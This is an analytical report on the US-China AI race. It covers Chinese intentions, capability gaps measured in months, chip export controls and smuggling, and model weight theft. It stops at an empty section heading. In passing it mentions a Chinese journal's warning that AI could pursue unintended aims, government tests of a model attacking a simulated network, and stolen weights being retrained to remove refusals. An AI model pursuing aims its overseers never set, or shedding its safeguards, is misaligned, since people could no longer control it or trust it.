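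Some Chinese companies do aim higher than their government. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive gave a keynote on a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence". NBC News Clone's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, a reworded copy of an NBC News story, treats the speech as a sign that China's approach was shifting. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu, two other leading developers, have said they want to build AGI. By November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had described recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) reports both remarks in *Trump on superintelligence* and has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

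These companies have much less to spend. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

### Is China racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, had presented evidence for this in The Wire China in 2025. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that the top leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of heavy investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project. They thought the race to AGI was real, but that it was between American companies. Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race have not yet appeared in AI.

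Much of this evidence comes from public documents or from the fact that nobody has seen certain things happen. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot watch Beijing deliberate, so they must infer its intentions from public messages and successive versions of its rules. A secret AGI programme would not appear in the AI Plus initiative.

A large state programme would still be hard to hide, because it would need to gather compute under central control. Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests how an intelligence service could look for such a programme, for example by monitoring how much electricity data centres draw from the grid, tracking smuggled chips and keeping lists of the most important researchers. A quieter effort inside companies that already own large data centres would leave fewer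 traces. The lack of visible signs is therefore good evidence against a crash programme but weak evidence against preparation for one.

Policy can change quickly, which is a better reason for doubt. In mid-November 2026, as jacquesthibs reports, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI that pursues aims people never intended and endangers humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no publication of comparable authority had warned of the danger so strongly. Some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the article did not call for slowing down. But leaders who believe an intelligence explosion is possible might hold back, or decide they cannot let the United States have one first.

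China could also refuse to stop even if it isn't racing. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) describes Beijing's attitude as being that Americans who fear their AI will escape are welcome to slow it down, but China will not slow its own to prevent that. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would press on if America slowed "complete BS". The United States has not slowed down, so neither view has been tested.

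On the public evidence, China's government is probably not trying to reach superintelligence first, but some of its companies would like to, and the government could join them at short notice. A wrong guess in either direction would be harmful. In Armstrong's model, a leader that overestimates its rival's enmity gives up safety unnecessarily, while one that underestimates it can lose the race. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. That would be low enough to keep its lead if the follower's enmity were 0.5, but it is actually 1. If the leader cannot react in time, the follower wins by choosing a safety level just below 0.3, and the chance of disaster is then slightly over 70%.

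### How rivalry becomes a race

Two governments that want different things can still push each other into a race, for example through a security dilemma, in which the steps one takes to protect itself threaten the other. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to protect America's lead. Beijing has since made self-reliance in semiconductors a priority of its Five-Year Plan. Of 20 minerals that matter for AI and related technology, China dominates nearly all and has put export controls on about half. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. But dependence can slow the escalation. JPMorganChase notes that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate while it relies on Chinese minerals.

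Belief in a winner-takes-all prize adds to the pressure. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Someone who believes this will accept large risks to gain six months. Chinese officials also think the country with the most powerful AI will hold power, according to VandeHei, but their policy is based on the idea that this power comes from using AI widely. In that case, a six-month delay matters little, because the gains build up over years and both countries can have them. The danger is that Beijing adopts the American belief after hearing it often enough.

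Governments also know too little about each other. They and their companies have little reason to disclose their progress or difficulties, as JPMorganChase observes, and outsiders' estimates can be too high or too low. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* finds evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress. Yet when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many of them learned that China was closer than they had thought.

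Companies that benefit from the claim that the United States and China are in an AI race help to spread it. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), the study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim behind the Transformer article, examines how they do this. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited the rivalry as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

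A company can profit from a claim and still be right. The companies also disagree about how America can win, with Anthropic wanting tighter export controls and Nvidia wanting looser ones. Their critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Altman's 2017 claim is the most useful of these examples because officials could look for the programme he described, and at least one of them was not convinced.

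A private company's product launch can alarm a whole country. DeepSeek's R1 appeared on the day that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke it. Several analysts thought that R1 instead strengthened the case for restricting China's access to chips. In 2026 the alarm was in China, where some people called Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds security flaws that experts had missed, a "reverse DeepSeek".

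### The German bomb and the missile gap

American governments have misjudged a rival's progress before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier, and the German army soon began paying for uranium research. In 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists in charge of the American effort, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

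By then the German army had lost interest, because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. Germany's physicists carried on with a small reactor project. The United States spent about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people on the Manhattan Project. Late in 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, resigned when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

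Starting the Manhattan Project was not obviously a mistake, since nobody in Washington in 1942 could rule out a German bomb. But Germany, the only rival that had justified the hurry, stopped trying to build one three years before the project succeeded, and the project did not slow down when its leaders found out. By then it had a budget, a workforce and new purposes, including the war against Japan.

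The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 began with real Soviet achievements, the test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. US intelligence estimates over the following year allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Soviet Union had only 4.

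The build-up continued despite better information. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, knew the Americans had learned how weak he was, and in 1962 he placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

The Soviet atomic bomb is a warning against underestimating how quickly a rival can catch up. In 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested one in August 1949. Its programme had been fairly small during the war, but Stalin made it a top priority within weeks of Hiroshima. People who think Beijing could change course quickly can cite this precedent, as can those who fear that an American success, or an all-out American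 race, would change Beijing's mind.

Three famous cases suggest what to look for, though they can't establish how often such fears turn out to be right. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Today's leading Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and let anyone download their models. They might stop for commercial reasons, but if several of them stopped at once while the state began to gather chips, the case that China is not racing would be much weaker.

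## How far behind the United States is China, and what decides whether it catches up?

If the Chinese government chose to race, it would start from where its companies already are. Estimates published in 2026 put them between five weeks and eight months behind the most capable American models available at the time. Much of that range comes from differences in the tests used and in how scores were converted into months.

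### Measuring a lead in months

Researchers usually measure China's lag by how long ago the United States was at China's current level, because nobody can observe in advance how long China will need to reach today's American level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls the first measure the backward-looking gap and the second the forward-looking gap. The two are equal only if China takes as long to make the same progress as the United States did.

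Comparing past models requires a single scale for models that took different tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, uses a method from school examinations. It gives every AI model a capability *θ* and every test question a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty therefore gets it right half the time. CAISI then chooses the values that best fit all the results, so a model is not marked down for taking harder tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index in a similar way.

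The scores below come from the data Epoch AI used in September 2026. On its release, each American model scored higher than any earlier model, and each Chinese model scored higher than any earlier Chinese model.

| Release date | Model | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | United States | 155.1 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | United States | 156.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | United States | 158.6 |
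| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | 161.7 |
| 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | China | 153.6 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | United States | 162.5 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | 157.3 |

On 15 July the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. An American model had first passed its score on 11 December, so China was about seven months behind. The next day Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, announced Kimi K3. An American model had first passed Kimi K3's score on 5 March, so the gap fell to 4.4 months. No Chinese company released anything better in the following weeks, so the gap grew by a day each day and reached 5.9 months by 1 September.

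Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American models' scores are right, Kimi K3 was about seven months behind on launch day at the bottom of that range and just under three months behind at the top.

Epoch AI made this comparison for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. Every record-setting model in those three years was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Kimi K3 brought the gap close to the bottom of the 4-to-14-month range, but not below it.

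### What Kimi K3 changed

Many people took the launch for a bigger advance. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's commanding lead was "gone". Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, had placed Kimi K3 above the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's general text ranking, Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought the model could narrow America's lead to weeks.

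One widely used index supports them. Using the index published by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Using Epoch AI's index, with a preliminary score, scaling01 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Kimi K3 is good at agent tasks and short programming tasks, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. It was much weaker at FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

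Moonshot's own results were similarly lopsided. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the tests covered vision or work by agents, and none covered cyber security, biology or chemistry.

Governments have published tests of Kimi K3 only in cyber security. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing centres asked models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to between 28 and 29. In a second test, models had to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. The strongest models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The assessment gives no overall gap in months.

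Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which few models had managed before. The centres point out that the simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack.

### Why the estimates disagree

The best-known official estimate is from CAISI, which judged in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months, because they put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

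The two sets of results differ mainly on tests that DeepSeek did not report. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not. Old tests also show smaller gaps between good models, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

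CAISI's figure also calls for caution. Outsiders cannot check a private test. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and only one of the nine tests it listed covered abstract reasoning, so that test could count for as much as a fifth of the result. For cyber security, it estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the controls on chip exports to China. In its favour, CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. Epoch AI's independent scores also produce nearly the same figure, since V4 Pro's 149.2 is just short of the 150 that GPT-5 reached eight and a half months earlier.

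Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's newest model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber security it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. This time the overall score left out abstract reasoning, so the fall in the lag from eight months to six may overstate how much China caught up. But UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found that the gap had narrowed, with GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

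The gap looks even smaller when measured in percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed" because in March the best American model led by only 2.7% on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the firm's figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

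A percentage gap like this depends on where the scale's zero is, which is usually arbitrary. On launch day, Kimi K3 scored 3% below the American record on Epoch AI's index, though it was more than four months behind. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 37% below GPT-5.5. User votes can also hide large differences in ability. The top models on such leaderboards score roughly 1,500, so a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and users prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. Someone who wants help with a cover letter may see no difference between two models that differ greatly on a week-long programming task.

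The best supported estimate is therefore that China was about four to eight months behind in general capability in the summer of 2026. That is close to the three to six months that *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (Recorded Future, 2025) estimated a year earlier, although both countries' models improved enormously in between. Later evidence conflicts. Bloomberg's figure suggests that the gap was still closing in September, but Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that it could grow to as much as nine months.

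### Models that companies have not released

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but a company may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company announced it for selected partners on 7 April and first sold a model of about the same strength, Fable 5, on 9 June. For about two months, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, no American model on general sale was as strong as Mythos Preview.

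eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening", because Chinese companies publish most of their best models while American companies hold theirs back. scaling01 argues that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up partly because American companies were delaying their strongest systems over legal concerns and worries about what the systems could do in cyber security and other dangerous fields. American companies also test for safety more thoroughly before a release, which could hide about another month of the American lead.

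Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so adding two months to the public gap isn't enough to correct it. The true gap is more uncertain than the published ranges suggest, and both governments are probably guessing about the other side.

Chinese companies may also take longer to match today's best American model than they took to match earlier ones. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's index and expected a Chinese company to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement, with a range of about nine to fourteen months. At the time of writing, Anthropic had been gaining about 25 points a year on that index and Moonshot about 14. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the trends showed Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. Both forecasts are weakly supported because they rely on straight lines through a few releases.

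### What China is short of

China has plenty of electricity. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, against about 4,400 in the United States. A data centre that draws a gigawatt all year uses about 9 terawatt-hours, less than a thousandth of China's supply. American data centre developers, by contrast, often wait years for a grid connection.

China also trains many of the top AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo studied the researchers behind the most selective fifth of the work at a leading AI conference in 2022, and found that 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. More of them worked in the United States (42%) than in China (28%), but to compete, China only has to keep more of the researchers it already trains.

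Chinese firms have less money to spend on AI than American ones. Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. JPMorganChase estimates that American firms spent roughly nine times that amount on AI in 2025 alone. But investors can supply money quickly. Zhipu was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion in July, according to CAISI, although its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million.

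Advanced chips are China's hardest shortage to fix. In 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's known large AI clusters, and China had about 15%. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year. Nvidia alone sells millions a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the American advantage in hardware is growing quickly, because controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips China can make and how good they are. Chinese chips also run on several incompatible software systems. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research institute, told China Daily that developers lose time whenever they move a model from one system to another.

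Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that compute was the main constraint on Chinese laboratories, partly because of export controls and partly because they lack capital. Tang Jie also lists high-end chips among the areas where China still needs to catch up.

If chips alone decided the race, China would be much further behind. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as much compute to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 took more than four times as much as Qwen3-Max, though it labels these estimates speculative. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the compute in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a 33-fold difference equals a lag of about 2.4 years (ln 33 ÷ ln 4.2) and a fourfold difference equals about a year, while the measured gap averaged seven months.

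Chinese companies have made up the difference with more efficient methods, according to *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026). US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for their progress. A follower also wastes less effort, because the leader has already shown which approaches work. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 4, which was four months older and, on those rough estimates, had used over a hundred times as much compute.

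These savings help most with matching a model that already exists. To get ahead, a company has to try many ideas that fail, and every trial uses chips. It also needs chips to serve its customers and to run agents in large numbers. China can probably keep the gap to several months with the chips it has, but overtaking the United States would be much harder unless it gets more chips or finds a method that needs far fewer. Still, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, thinks a Chinese company could lead the world within three to five years, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*.

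### What automated research could do to the lead

AI that does AI research could make chips matter more, because the number of automated researchers a country can run depends on how many chips it has.

Suppose that AI doubles the speed of research once it passes a certain level, and that China gets there seven months after the United States. In those seven months, American companies make as much progress as they used to make in fourteen. What happens next depends on how much Chinese research speeds up:

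- If it also doubles its speed, China covers the same ground in seven months. The lead is as long as before but contains twice as much progress.
- If it has too few chips and speeds up only by half, it needs more than nine months, and the lead goes on growing.
- If it can also learn from what the Americans have done, and so moves at four times its old speed, it needs three and a half months, and the lead shrinks.

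A lead could also collapse if the leader's progress stalls, since automated researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and the easiest improvements may run out. A rival that stole the weights of the leader's best model would have the same automated researchers, but it would still need chips to run them.

China would start this phase with models that can already help with AI research. One task that speeds up this research is writing low-level code that gets the most out of a chip, and scaling01 found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on a test of it. The American advantage may lie less in having better automated researchers than in having more of them.

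The recent rate of progress gives a rough idea of how much more capable a lead makes the leader's models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. It reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Seven months is about 1.9 doublings, or a factor of 3.8. If the leader's model can complete 27-hour tasks, the longest METR found among public models, a model seven months behind could complete tasks of about 7 hours. A four-month lead would give a factor of just over two, and a nine-month lead would give a factor of between five and six.

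A four-fold difference in task length does not show that the leader is four times as powerful, or that it could disarm or coerce a nuclear power. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and a model that fails half of them needs supervision. An army or a factory gains nothing from a better model until it has reorganised to use one. The calculation also assumes that Chinese models follow the American path after a fixed delay, which METR did not test.

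The choice of estimate also matters for safety. An American company that believed it was seven months ahead could spend most of that time on extra tests, but if it believed it was only five weeks ahead, it would think it had almost no time to spare.

### Could another state get there on its own?

No country other than China is close to the United States in AI. The strongest European model in Epoch AI's September data is Mistral Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released in April 2026. It scored 142.5, a level OpenAI had passed 16 months earlier. The best Chinese model that month was five months behind. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, but an American company owns it.

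The United Arab Emirates was an early contender. Its Falcon-180B was one of the largest open-weight models in the world in September 2023, but it scored 111.7 when GPT-4 was already at about 126, and none of the country's later models in the data scored higher. The Gulf states now spend more visibly on data centres than on their own models. The Emirates plans a campus near Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, but it depends on American chips, which need export licences from Washington, and American companies would use much of it.

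India has the engineers but little compute. By late 2025 its national AI programme offered researchers and companies about 38,000 AI chips, while xAI had about 200,000 in a single cluster in Memphis. Europe's largest public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000. The European Union has proposed several centres with around 100,000 chips each, which would have been large in 2024 but are about half the size of xAI's cluster.

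Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot legally buy the best American chips and have no advanced chipmaking industry. Epoch AI's data includes no model from any of the three, or from India. That may be partly because nobody tested their models, but a model near the frontier would have attracted attention. A secret programme is conceivable, though it would have to hide tens of thousands of smuggled chips and the power stations that supply them.

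This is why scaling01, like most analysts, treats the race as a contest between the United States and China, which have the best models, most of the research and most of the compute. Europe has enough money and talent to compete, but scaling01 thinks it has not tried seriously. If it began now, it would still need years to build the data centres. Very few of the 37 countries with AGI projects in the 2020 survey have the chips to carry them out. For most of the others, the quickest way to get a leading model is to obtain a copy of someone else's.

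## Can chips and models be kept from rivals?

A state that cannot make enough advanced chips can try to buy, smuggle or rent them. If it cannot train a leading model, it can steal, imitate or download one. The United States uses export law to keep chips from China, but it has left the protection of models mostly to the companies that build them.

### How the chip controls work

An exporter needs an American licence to send an advanced AI chip to China, even if the chip has never been in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but the US government claims authority over them because TSMC uses American technology to make them.

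The rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold for a licence is 4,800.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit the rules. The first controls, in October 2022, applied only to chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. A year later the government stopped using data exchange speed to decide which chips to control. Nvidia then made the H20, a much slower chip with fast memory, which suits running a model better than training one. In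 April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, and that summer it agreed to grant them.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and for the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in January 2026 it also relaxed the export rules for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, now judges applications to sell the H200 chip to China case by case, where it used to presume refusal (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20.

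Chipmaking tools are harder to smuggle than chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Each weighs about 180 tonnes and needs regular servicing by ASML's engineers, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one to China. The United States restricted sales of its own companies' tools to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added restrictions in 2023. Chinese factories can still make advanced chips on older machines, but the process takes more steps and produces more defective chips. Bills in the US Senate would compel allies to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

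### Megaspeed and the smuggled chips

The best-known suspected case of chip smuggling involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with close ties to China. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). It put chips in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that it also sent some chips to China, which would have been illegal.

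When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling anything.

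The authorities knew of the suspicions long before they acted on them publicly. According to a government statement quoted by Tang, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Bloomberg nevertheless found $787 million of later imports (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. He had returned to the post by early December.

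On 8 December the Justice Department charged Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China for Megaspeed and others. According to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026), prosecutors allege that the group kept non-working replicas to show inspectors after the real servers were gone, though no court has tested the charge yet.

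In a similar case, a little-known firm in Bangkok reportedly received servers that would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, though Thailand has only a few hundred. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, rented banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Grunewald observes that in most of these cases, an obscure company orders and receives far more chips than it has a clear use for.

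Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. Epoch AI added up the public allegations through the end of 2025, and its total was equivalent to almost 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself. The real figure could be lower, because most of the allegations remain unproved, or higher, because the total leaves out undetected smuggling.

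SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, gives a much higher figure. Its *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so the chips in Epoch AI's total would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. The SemiAnalysis figure runs to a date almost a year later, which explains part of the difference.

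Some of SemiAnalysis's evidence is private, but some comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the difference consists of servers that travelled through other countries. Many were ordinary servers, which are legal, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that only AI servers reach. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Licensed sales cannot explain most of that. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered China legally, and at eight chips to a $400,000 server, they would be worth about $2 billion.

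### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap in the controls, and in August a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies rent chips overseas, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

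The Commerce Department announced a rule against such remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

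A "large amount" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would need more than seven months to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train it. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres, which would be enough to run models for customers but of little use for one large training run.

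Some gaps remain. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, so officials must be able to tell those apart from other work on the same chips. Nanos and colleagues also note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from China.

The rule had effects within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's research, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since then at $12.58 billion. But renting did have one advantage for Washington, because it can cut off a rented chip in Malaysia at 90 days' notice but cannot switch off a smuggled or Chinese one.

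### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, gets the result of the whole training run. For a model with a trillion weights, the file is a terabyte or two, which a fast connection can carry in under an hour. The thief can then run the model and cheaply retrain it to remove its refusals. But the thief still needs chips, and does not get the people, data and unpublished methods that would produce the next model.

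*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, describes five levels of protection against theft. A company at level 1 can keep out amateurs. At level 2 it can resist professional hackers looking for easy targets, and at level 3 crime syndicates and dishonest employees. Level 4 protects against the routine operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 against their highest-priority operations. RAND judged that reaching level 5 would take years and require help from national security agencies. A government that believed a few months' lead could decide its future would make stealing the weights a priority, so a company in a race between states needs level 5.

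Few leaks or thefts of AI technology are publicly known, and those are fairly modest. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that states fail to steal this technology, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

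Export law does little to keep model weights from rivals. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to send the weights of some advanced models abroad, but the rule of November 2026 abolished that requirement, as Morrison Foerster notes. The licence requirement could have stopped a company from moving its weights to a foreign data centre where they were easier to steal, but it would not have stopped a spy from stealing them.

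### Training on a rival's answers

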